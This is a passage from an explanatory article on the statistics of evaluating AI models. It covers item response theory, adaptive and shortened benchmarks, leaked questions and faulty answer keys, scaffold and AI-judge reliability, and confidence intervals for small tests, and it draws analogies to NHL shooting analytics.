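As *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI tests measure, points out, models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates. The surprise is that the model that solved the two hardest items doesn't come first. When every model takes the same items, the estimate depends only on the total discrimination of the items solved, which is 3 for the first model, 2.5 for the second and 1.5 for the third. Difficulty drops out. If all three items had a discrimination of 1, all three models would get an ability of 0.80. (Three items are also far too few. The gap of 1.55 between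 the first and last models has a standard error of about 1.75.)

Difficulty matters when models answer different items. If all items have equal discrimination, the same score of 20 out of 30 implies an ability one unit higher when every item is one unit harder. Hockey players always take different shots, but models on an ordinary benchmark answer the same items, and comparing them item by item already cancels much of the shared difficulty. For AI, item response theory is therefore mainly useful for giving more weight to informative items, choosing which items to ask, and predicting the answers to the rest.

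### What was left of shooting talent

Kierans applied this kind of adjustment to NHL forwards. A machine-learning model first estimated the chance that each shot attempt would score. A logistic regression then gave each forward a coefficient for how much he raised or lowered the log-odds of a goal relative to that estimate. The regression is close to an item response model in which every shot has the same discrimination.

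With the NHL's public data, the forwards' coefficients for 2016–19 explained 15.2% of the variance in their coefficients for 2019–20 ($R^2 = 0.152$). Kierans then repeated the analysis with data that the independent analyst Corey Sznajder had tracked by hand. His data also include the passes before each shot, such as passes across the middle of the ice, which force the goalie to move. When the model included passes, $R^2$ fell to 0.010.

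One explanation is that the players who seemed talented were getting better scoring chances. A forward who plays for years beside an excellent passer will keep scoring more often than shot location predicts, and a model without passing data will attribute the extra goals to the forward's talent. The other explanation is that the second dataset was too small, with 188,017 attempts instead of 542,223. Kierans accepts that luck could have produced the result.

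The reliability formula gives a rough idea of how much the smaller sample matters. If talent doesn't change, $R^2$ between two periods should equal the product of their reliabilities. The public data had roughly 690 attempts per forward in the first period and 250 in the second, so an $R^2$ of 0.152 implies an $M$ of about 610 attempts. The hand-tracked data had roughly 435 and 135 attempts per forward, so with the same $M$, its $R^2$ should have been about 0.07.

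The smaller sample therefore accounts for about half of the fall. The predicted correlation was 0.27 and the observed correlation was 0.10, about two standard errors lower. This weakly favours the view that some of the apparent talent came from passing. For defensemen, $R^2$ instead rose from 0.001 without passes to 0.017 with them, which is probably noise.

Once Kierans had shrunk forwards' shooting percentages towards the average, adding the talent coefficient didn't significantly improve predictions of their 2019–20 percentages with either dataset. That makes sense, because getting to good locations is a lasting trait, and adjusting for location removes information that helps predict next season.

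Noel's skill-adjusted model from November 2025 showed a somewhat larger effect, with the largest gains among the most skilled players. For those players, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen goal above a randomly chosen save rose from 72.4% to 76.2%. But the scoring chance estimated from location and context was still by far the most important input, and Noel concludes that elite scorers stand out mainly by getting into good positions.

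### Choosing each question to suit the model

Fluid Benchmarking, a method from September 2025, uses item response theory to choose questions during the test. It updates its estimate of the model's ability after every answer, then asks the question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer should narrow the estimate. For the two-parameter model, this is $a_j^2P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})$. If two questions have the same discrimination, one that the model has a 50% chance of solving is about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of solving. The questions get harder when the model answers correctly and easier when it doesn't. Most models will therefore solve around half of their questions, so they can be compared only by their ability estimates.

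Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the item parameters on 102 earlier models and six benchmarks. They then tested the method on saved versions of six other models at between 61 and 94 stages of training each. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another test of the same ability, and how much its score jumped around from one stage of training to the next:

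| Items | Rank error: random items, accuracy | Rank error: random items, ability | Rank error: Fluid | Fluctuation: random items, accuracy | Fluctuation: random items, ability | Fluctuation: Fluid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

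Fifty chosen items did better than 500 random ones on both measures. The middle columns show results for random items scored with an ability estimate, so the effect of the scoring can be separated from the effect of choosing the items. The scoring accounts for more of the improvement in rank, and the choice of items accounts for most of the improvement in steadiness. With 500 random items, ability scoring was no steadier than plain accuracy.

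The method also avoids questions with wrong answer keys, because they usually separate models poorly and so have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones, compared with 0.01 in a set chosen by Fluid Benchmarking.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried a variable-length test, which stopped once the standard error of the ability estimate was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model on one benchmark, reaching this precision took around 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

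### Estimating a full score from a few answers

Other methods try to predict the score a model would get on the whole benchmark. *HSPR*, from October 2026, does this for AI agents on programming tasks. It groups tasks that earlier agents solved and failed in exactly the same pattern, and gives each group an uncertain success rate for the new agent. It then keeps choosing tasks whose results should tell it most, usually about the full score. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, tested it on four sets of tasks from the SWE-bench family, using a tenth of each:

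| Task set | Tasks used | Average error, random sample | Average error, HSPR | Largest error, random sample | Largest error, HSPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lite | 30 of 300 | 6.6 points | 1.9 points | 19.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Verified | 50 of 500 | 5.5 points | 1.9 points | 15.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Full | 229 of 2,294 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Pro | 73 of 730 | 3.8 points | 2.1 points | 10.2 points | 4.6 points |

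On Verified, a random sample would need about 240 tasks to match the average error HSPR achieves with 50. Most of the gain comes from choosing tasks as the answers arrive. When Chen and colleagues picked tasks at random but kept the rest of the method, the average error over the four sets rose from 1.7 points to 3.1.

These errors are distances from the full benchmark score, though, not from the true score. For an agent that solves about half of the 500 Verified tasks, the full score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and HSPR's error has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Together, these give the estimate a standard error of about 3.3 points relative to the true score. The standard error for 50 random tasks is 7.1 points, so the improvement is still large, but closer to twofold than threefold.

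Scores must also be adjusted for the difficulty of the chosen tasks. On Pro, a rival method picks the tasks whose success rates among earlier agents were closest to 50%. It ranked new agents almost correctly, but its raw averages differed from their full scores by 23 points. A regression fitted to earlier agents reduced the error on the same tasks to 3.4 points.

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, July 2026) also determines the number of questions. It assumes that a new model will do about equally well on groups of questions that earlier models found similar. It stops when its estimate has settled and its 95% interval for the full score is narrower than a width the tester sets. The paper tests widths from 0.5 to 3 points. Even for a 3-point width, a random sample would need about 810 items from a 1,000-item benchmark if the model solves half of the benchmark.

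To compare methods over all possible test lengths, Cordero Encinar and colleagues combine each method's errors into one index, where lower is better and errors on longer tests get more weight. On MMLU-Pro, BayesAME scored 30 and the average of a random sample scored 40. BayesAME's index fell to 13 when it used the probability each model gave to the right answer, instead of only whether the model answered correctly.

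### When a new model is unlike the earlier ones

All of these methods use earlier models' answers to estimate how hard each question is. If different questions are hard for a new model, those difficulties are wrong for it, and relying on them more makes the estimate worse. Fluid Benchmarking also works poorly for a model that is better than all its predecessors, because every question that no earlier model solved gets the same maximum difficulty. The test soon reaches a block of questions that it can't rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item parameters regularly.

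In the HSPR tests on the Full set, none of the earlier agents had solved about 41% of the tasks, and new agents solved only 1.8% of that group. If a much better agent could solve 40% of them, a method that assumed 1.8% and never tested the agent on those tasks would underestimate its overall score by about 16 percentage points. HSPR gives some protection against this because it treats each group's success rate as uncertain. It drew about 30 of its 229 tasks (13%) from this group, while a version without that uncertainty drew fewer than one on average. But Chen and colleagues haven't tested HSPR on large changes in model family or scaffold.

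*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods for this kind of failure on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per model. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, fitting a regression to a random sample of questions reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the scores on the sample. When the new models were stronger than all the earlier ones, most methods were no more accurate than the sample average.

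Cordero Encinar and colleagues measured how large the failure can be. They took the ten best models on each benchmark as the new ones, left out the next 20% to create a gap, and fitted the methods to weaker models. Here is their error index for three benchmarks (IFEval tests whether models follow instructions), with the result for similar models first and for stronger models second:

| Method | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | GPQA |
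| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of a random sample | 40, 45 | 72, 65 | 76, 82 |
| BayesAME | 30, 37 | 50, 58 | 62, 69 |
| Corrected random sample | 31, 38 | 57, 61 | 67, 73 |
| Item response theory, random items | 46, 156 | 79, 212 | 90, 91 |
| Regression on a random sample | 91, 670 | 76, 466 | 99, 403 |

On MMLU-Pro, the index for item response theory more than tripled, while the index for the random sample rose by only 12%. On GPQA, item response theory hardly got worse, so how much a method worsens depends on the benchmark too. The index exaggerates how badly the regression fails, because the regression's error doesn't disappear even when the new model has answered every question. These tests also used random items, so they don't show how Fluid Benchmarking's adaptive selection of items would perform.

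The corrected random sample, which Zhang and colleagues brought to this problem from other areas of statistics, shows how to borrow more safely. It uses predictions from earlier models only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{s} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\bar{g}_\text{rest}-\bar{g}_\text{sample}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the new model's average on the $n$ sampled questions out of $N$, and $\bar{g}$ is its average predicted score on the sampled questions or on the rest. Suppose a model scores 80% on 50 of 500 questions, and the predictions average 78% on those 50 but 74% on the other 450. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate drops to 76.4%. If the predictions are all 20 points too low, the error cancels in the subtraction. If they are useless, the correction adds some noise but little bias.

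This safety comes with a smaller gain. For the stronger models on MMLU-Pro, both the corrected sample and BayesAME had an index about 16% or 17% below that of the simple average, compared with about 25% for similar models. BayesAME chose its questions at random in that test, as it does when too many questions have identical records among earlier models, so its advantage came from the adjustment rather than from how it selected questions.

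*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of shortened benchmarks, reports a much larger failure. Using 10% of the tasks in an agent benchmark, one learned method missed the full-benchmark scores by an average of 42 points, while a random sample of the same size missed by 1.2. With half of the tasks, the learned method was still off by 15 points and the random sample by 0.4.

More recent reference models should help. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found smaller errors when the earlier models included recent releases and a close peer of the model being predicted, though it predicts whole benchmark scores rather than answers to single questions. Both may be missing for the first model of a new kind.

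## Where a model's capability differs from a player's skill

The same formulas have worked for goals and correct answers, but models are otherwise not much like hockey players. Testers can gather far more evidence about one model than anyone will ever have about one forward. However, a benchmark score can be wrong in ways a shooting percentage can't.

### Rerunning and ageing

With an $M$ of 205, a forward's shooting percentage needs about 820 shots to reach a reliability of 0.8. At 200 shots a season, that takes four years, by which time the forward is older and probably has new linemates, so the early shots describe a somewhat different player. A model with fixed weights (the numbers set by its training) can answer 820 questions in an afternoon, and its true score doesn't change as the tester collects more answers.

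Fixed weights also seem to behave much the same wherever they run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* used one AI judge through two different providers, and the variance between the two copies was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the variance between different current models. However, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first exact copies of earlier ones, because the service that handled the requests was reusing stored responses. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

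The NHL's mix of talent changes slowly, so an analyst can reuse an $M$ from a few seasons ago. But a benchmark that distinguished between models of one generation may not do so for the next, so Hardy and colleagues recommend estimating reliability again whenever the competing models change.

### Selected players and related models

By the time a forward has taken 200 NHL shots, scouts and coaches have spent years weeding out poor shooters. Those who remain have similar shooting skill, which is why $M$ is so large. Nobody filters models this way before a test, so 30 items are enough to separate a weak model from a leading one. But leading models are similar to one another, so 30 items can't reliably rank them, as with NHL forwards and a small sample of shots.

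*Ask Which, Not How Good* measured how much harder it is to tell AI systems apart when all of them are frontier models. In one set of questions, chosen because they separated AI systems well, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores, but only 1.9% among ten current frontier models. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, that share fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. It fell proportionally least on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, from 19.2% to 15.7%. Neighbours in the top ten had true scores only about 0.01 points apart on a scale from 0 to 5, and a test with one judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

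Unlike most hockey players, models on a leaderboard are also often related to one another. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of which were further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance relevant to ranking, more than the model's architecture did.

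Related models make any estimate of $M$ less certain than the number of entries suggests. The estimated variance among $k$ independent models typically has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 32% for twenty models. If the twenty are five near-copies of each of four base models, the estimate rests on only four values, and the typical error is 82%. $M$ is inversely proportional to this variance, so the stabilisation point and the strength of the prior used for shrinkage could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The one benefit is that a parent model's score is a good starting point for estimating the scores of models derived from it.

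### What the score is meant to describe

Taking shots in games is part of an NHL forward's job. A benchmark is closer to a shooting drill, so the reader has to decide what its score should describe. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 law questions correctly, and gets the same 400 right on every run. Its score of 80% is exact for those 500 questions, and has a standard error of 1.8 points as an estimate for similar questions. The score could also be used to estimate how well the model would do a lawyer's job, but nobody can calculate the error of that estimate from the 500 answers.

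NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on similar ones. The full publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also shows how a statistical model can separate the sources of variance and estimate each question's difficulty. But the standard errors, stabilisation points and rank intervals in earlier sections don't apply to professional work unless the questions are a sample of that work.

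Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show how one benchmark score can fit different descriptions of a model's capability. Every emerald examined so far is green. The same observations fit the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, a high score on law questions fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at questions that come with all the relevant text". These descriptions differ only on other tasks, such as finding the current law and writing a memo with citations, so another thousand questions of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

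Several steps separate a test score from its consequences at work. In Reynolds's example, the test measures a model's answers, but a law firm uses a product that adds search to the model. A lawyer then reviews the output, and the firm cares about the errors that reach clients. Every step can have good evidence while the whole argument has no support, because one study may not measure what the next one takes as its starting point. Reynolds cites sellers of legal research tools who advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of the products' design. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

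*ASSERT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing generative AI, includes a similar warning about its confidence intervals. More test conversations make the estimated compliance rate more precise for the kind of conversation the audit generates, but they give no information about other kinds.

Even benchmarks for AI agents can rank models quite differently. Hardy and colleagues compared model rankings on nine of them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values ranged from 0.59 down to −0.40. The lowest was between AssistantBench, which has 33 web-search tasks, and a set of 50 programming tasks. Noise on such short tests pulls the values towards zero, but it wouldn't normally turn strong agreement into −0.40. The programming scores would therefore have been little help to someone choosing a web assistant.

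Direct evidence about real work is harder to find. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton to draft NIST guidance, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. It describes its findings as preliminary but consistent with growing reports from the field that agents do worse in use than on benchmarks. The most convincing test is to try the system on a sample of the actual work. The sampling formulas then apply again, because the test items are drawn from the work itself.

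### Leaked questions and wrong answers

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the assumptions needed to infer a model's general performance from its score. One is that the test is large enough. Another is that the test data are independent of the models, which is false when test questions leak into the training data.

Suppose a model would solve 70% of new problems, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score about 76%, since $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$. The extra 6 points come from memorisation rather than luck, so they don't regress when the tester reruns the test. Six points is 0.7 standard errors on 30 items but about 7 on 3,000 items with the same share memorised, so the longer test makes the false result look more convincing. Shrinkage doesn't help much either, because it moves a score less when the test is longer.

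A leak makes a model's score drop on new items, but regression to the mean can cause a similar drop. A score raised by a lucky choice of items also holds up on a rerun of the same items and tends to fall on new ones. The size of the drop is the best clue to its cause. If a model with a true accuracy of 70% takes two different sets of 500 equally hard problems, the difference between its scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a 6-point drop would be fairly suspicious. With 30 problems in each set, the standard error is 11.8 points, and a 6-point drop would be unremarkable.

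Keeping the questions secret is the surest protection. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that uses data hidden from model developers (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Researchers can contribute new data sets for NIST to run on leading models, and developers can submit models for testing.

Wrong answer keys also distort scores in a way that adding items can't correct. If a quarter of the keys are wrong and no model matches them, every gap between models shrinks by a quarter, and detecting a gap takes about 1.8 times as many items. Real errors can be worse, because they may affect some models more than others.

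Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, is a prominent example. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all of it with the help of experts and AI models. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and listed the other 689 as uncertain. (Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores.) They then ran several models five times each on the text-only questions. Here are six of the models, with separate columns for the items where the question or answer had changed:

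| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

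For most of the models, the gain on all items is about 26% of the gain on the changed items, so roughly a quarter of the scored items must have had a faulty question or answer. The models' overall order stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from about 7 points to 5, although removing neutral errors should have widened it. GPT-5.2 went from third place to first on the changed items, so the faulty items had evidently lowered its score more than those of its closest rivals.

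The low original scores on the changed items are partly a selection effect. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between AI models and the answer key as one sign of a faulty item, and models are bound to score badly on items picked that way. AI models also suggested some of the corrections, so the new keys could be biased towards answers models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

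Checking thousands of questions by hand takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones to check first. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) put each question to six models 20 times and flagged it if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. They repeated this with three different groups of models. On GPQA's science questions, they flagged 48% to 58% of the items. On MATH's competition problems, they flagged 4% to 8%, not much above the 5% that chance alone could produce. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, they flagged 4% to 28%, depending on the group of models.

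Those figures do not measure the share of broken questions. Twenty answers per model can show that a weaker model really does better on a question, but not why. The answer key may be wrong, or the weaker model may have learned that particular fact. Hu and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason to look at the question.

### Scaffolds and linemates

A good scaffold helps a model by giving it better tools and more useful feedback, roughly as a good passer helps a forward by creating easier shots. How much of the result comes from the scaffold or the linemates matters mainly to someone who wants the model or the player without them.

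Hardy and colleagues separated these contributions in nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (They counted different reasoning settings of one model as different models.) The shares below refer to variance in log-odds. The last column assumes that all models use the same scaffolds on the same tasks:

| Source of variance | Share | Effect on the ranking of models |
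| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty of tasks | 33% | None |
| Differences between benchmarks | 26% | None |
| Chance and anything left over | 24% | Averages out over many tasks |
| Scaffolds that suit particular tasks | 5% | None |
| Differences between models | 3.3% | The signal |
| Scaffolds that suit particular benchmarks | 3% | None |
| Differences between scaffolds | 2% | None |
| Models that suit particular benchmarks | 2.0% | Distorts it |
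| Models that suit a scaffold on one benchmark | 1.4% | Distorts it |
| Models that suit a scaffold in general | 0.8% | Distorts it |
| Models that suit particular tasks | 0.3% | Averages out over many tasks |

General differences between models account for only 3.3% of the variance, but more than two-thirds of the variance doesn't affect the ranking, because it comes from tasks that are hard or easy for every model. With one benchmark, one scaffold and very many tasks, the reliability of the model ranking is $3.3/(3.3+2.0+1.4+0.8)$, or 0.44. Spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks divides the 2.0 and the 1.4 by nine and raises the reliability to 0.74. Both figures are close to the projections that Hardy and colleagues made with a fuller statistical model. By the same calculation, also running every model with a second scaffold would raise the reliability to a little over 0.8.

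Reliability varied widely between benchmarks, and their length didn't explain the differences. CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, had a reliability of 0.84 for ranking models with only 45 tasks. Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, had a reliability of 0.15 with 300 tasks, and unlimited tasks would raise that only to 0.153. Rankings from two scaffolds running the same models would also agree very poorly on Online-Mind2Web, with an estimated reliability of 0.15, compared with 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

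Small changes to a system can also affect its score. In its main comparison, *Ask Which, Not How Good* tested 14 models with three prompt set-ups each, for a total of 42 systems. On MT-Bench, the set-up accounted for 56% of the variance between systems, so a system's rank depended largely on its prompt.

Testers have a big advantage over hockey analysts because they can run every model with every scaffold on the same tasks, while a forward can't play the same season with every possible pair of linemates. Few testers do this, though. In the agent data, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, and 12 of the 54 models ran with only one scaffold. Cost is presumably one reason, since Hardy and colleagues put the price of all these runs at more than $47,000.

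Judging whether a system passes a fixed threshold is harder than ranking systems, because the difficulty of the tasks no longer cancels out. An easy set of tasks can lift every system over the threshold. On all nine benchmarks, scores were less reliable for this purpose than for ranking, and on several their reliability for it was close to zero.

### AI judges

Human scorers record where hockey shots are taken, and some make errors that more home games would only repeat. But whether a shot went in is rarely in doubt. When a model writes an essay or gives advice, there is no equally clear result, so an AI judge often grades the response.

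The earlier result from *Ask Which, Not How Good*, that reliability with one judge levels off between 0.60 and 0.79 however many items a benchmark has, came from a panel of nine judges. They included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and the duplicate reached through a second provider. The study's preferred figures use only the six current judges, and they are much better:

| Item set | Limit with one judge, panel of nine | Limit with one judge, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 on 30 items, panel of nine | Judges needed, six current judges |
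| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Chosen to separate systems | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

There is still a limit, but how low it is depends on the judges. (On MT-Bench it is just under 0.8, so one judge never quite gets there.)

The limit also rose, to 0.986, when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.93, is as high as the best figure in the table. Choosing between answers brings a different bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind, so evaluators need to run every comparison in both orders.

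Consistent judges can still be wrong. *Ask Which, Not How Good* also compared AI judges with three human experts on summaries written by 16 systems. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Across all configurations, the judges found 23% to 32% of the experts' top three, compared with 19% for random picks. The agreement may be low partly because the experts' own ranking is noisy. Relative to the real differences between systems, the experts disagreed with one another at least two and a half times as much as the AI judges did.

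Reliability statistics can also seem to measure a judge when they mostly reflect the answers it grades. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this with KR-20, a relative of the KR-21 formula that allows items to differ in difficulty. Zhu wrote 210 short science answers and knew in advance which of the ten points on its checklist each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged every point. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it misjudged about 4.7% of the points. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

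A perfect judge would have scored no higher than 0.52, so that figure doesn't by itself show that the judge was mediocre. The two scores are close partly by coincidence, because the judge's errors came in clusters, which happened to raise its KR-20. In simulations with the same error rate, though, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that made twice as many errors could get the same KR-20 if the answers were more varied. The reliability of shooting percentages depends on the spread of skill among players in the same way.

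Zhu argues that a team needs correct verdicts to compare with the judge's, or at least several wordings of the judge's instructions to see whether its decisions change. The comparison with correct verdicts was far more informative here than the coefficient. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were there. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a team could rewrite those five.

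## How to report and rank models tested on few items

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a model solves all 30 items on a test, its estimated standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/30}$, which is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this interval means the model will never get a problem of this kind wrong. A forward with no goals on 20 shots gets an interval from 0% to 0%, although a true 10% shooter has a 12% chance of scoring on none of 20 shots. At 29 correct out of 30, the interval runs from 90% to an impossible 103%.

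### Intervals for short tests

These failures arise because the usual method estimates the standard error from the observed score, which is itself noisy. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, uses the standard error that each possible true score would imply. It keeps every true score $p$ for which the observed score $\hat p$ is at most $z = 1.96$ standard errors away, meaning that $|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

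$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, or 30/33.84. The middle of the interval is the score the model would have if it answered 3.84 extra items and got half of them right, so the method shrinks the score slightly towards 50%.

A Bayesian alternative starts from a prior in which every true score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $s$ correct answers on $n$ items, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval leaves out 2.5% of it at each end. The two methods nearly agree:

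| Correct | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 89% to 99.9% |
| 29 of 30 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 99% |
| 21 of 30 | 54% to 86% | 52% to 83% | 52% to 83% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested 95% intervals for accuracy on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 items, the usual interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the items, also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on the smallest benchmarks.

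That average hides how much worse the usual interval is for the most accurate models. On 30 items, it contains the true accuracy 96% of the time when that accuracy is 50%, but only 78% of the time when it is 95%. This is mostly because a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 21% chance of a perfect score, which gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval still contains the true accuracy 94% of the time for such a model.

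The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the prior that the method assumes. But Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where models were mostly strong or mostly weak, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. They don't say how many items are enough for the usual interval to be safe, because that depends on the context. When questions came in groups, even clustered standard errors gave poor coverage on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well.

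Both formulas apply to one run on independent items, so five runs on 30 items don't count as 150 trials. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* reports 95% intervals for measures of repeated success, such as the chance of solving a problem on all of 60 attempts. With five attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, those intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

### Reporting five models on 40 items

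Suppose five models each attempt the same 40 items once:

| Model | Correct | Score | Wilson 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 34 | 85.0% | 70.9% to 92.9% |
| B | 32 | 80.0% | 65.2% to 89.5% |
| C | 31 | 77.5% | 62.5% to 87.7% |
| D | 23 | 57.5% | 42.2% to 71.5% |
| E | 12 | 30.0% | 18.1% to 45.4% |

An ordinary leaderboard would print the first three columns and call A the winner. The intervals show how little is known about each model, but the models answered the same items, so the tester should also compare them item by item. The exact test from earlier needs only the items on which two models disagree:

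| Pair | Only the first solved it | Only the second solved it | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| B and C | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| D and E | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| A and C | 6 | 3 | 0.51 |
| A and D | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| B and D | 11 | 2 | 0.022 |

The first four rows compare neighbours. Comparing only neighbours would miss the difference between A and D, which is one of the clearest in the table. E solved nothing that A, B or C missed, so its comparisons with those three models all have p-values far below 0.001. Five models make ten pairs, so the simplest correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below 0.005. At that threshold, D differs from A and E, but not clearly from B or C.

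These results don't divide neatly into ranks or even separate tiers, because the test separated A from D but didn't separate B or C from either. A tester can show this by giving each model one or more letters, so that two models share a letter if the test didn't separate them. A gets "a", B and C get "ab", D gets "b", and E gets "c".

The tester could write, "Five models attempted the same 40 items once each. A, B and C scored highest, but we can't rank them against each other. A did better than D, but we can't rank D against B or C. E did worse than all the others." The tester should also give the size of the gaps. A leads B by 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −9 to 19 points from the paired formula. A's 85% is probably a bit too high, since A came first. If the tester adds shrunken estimates, the raw scores and the reference group should appear beside them.

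Readers also need to know the exact model versions, prompts, temperature, thinking budget, scaffold and its tools, number of runs and marking rule. If the developer tried other versions on the same items, readers need to know how many. Because NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, it also helps to state whether an interval describes these 40 items or the wider set of problems like them. The Wilson intervals above describe the wider set.

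Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish results for coding agents with very little information about the scaffold, prompts, tools or sampling. In the first week of September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 appeared from the published scores to be better at agentic coding than OpenAI's GPT-6 and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that conclusion because differences in set-up can make the scores impossible to compare. Reporting an interval around each score would not have solved this problem.

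### Why overlapping intervals don't prove a tie

The intervals for A and D overlap slightly, as do those for D and E, even though the exact test separates both pairs. This is partly because non-overlap is a stricter criterion than significance at the 5% level. If two scores have the same standard error $s$, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds $2 \times 1.96\,s$, or $3.92\,s$. But the standard error of the gap between two independent scores is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds $2.77\,s$. Requiring the intervals to separate is therefore equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.006.

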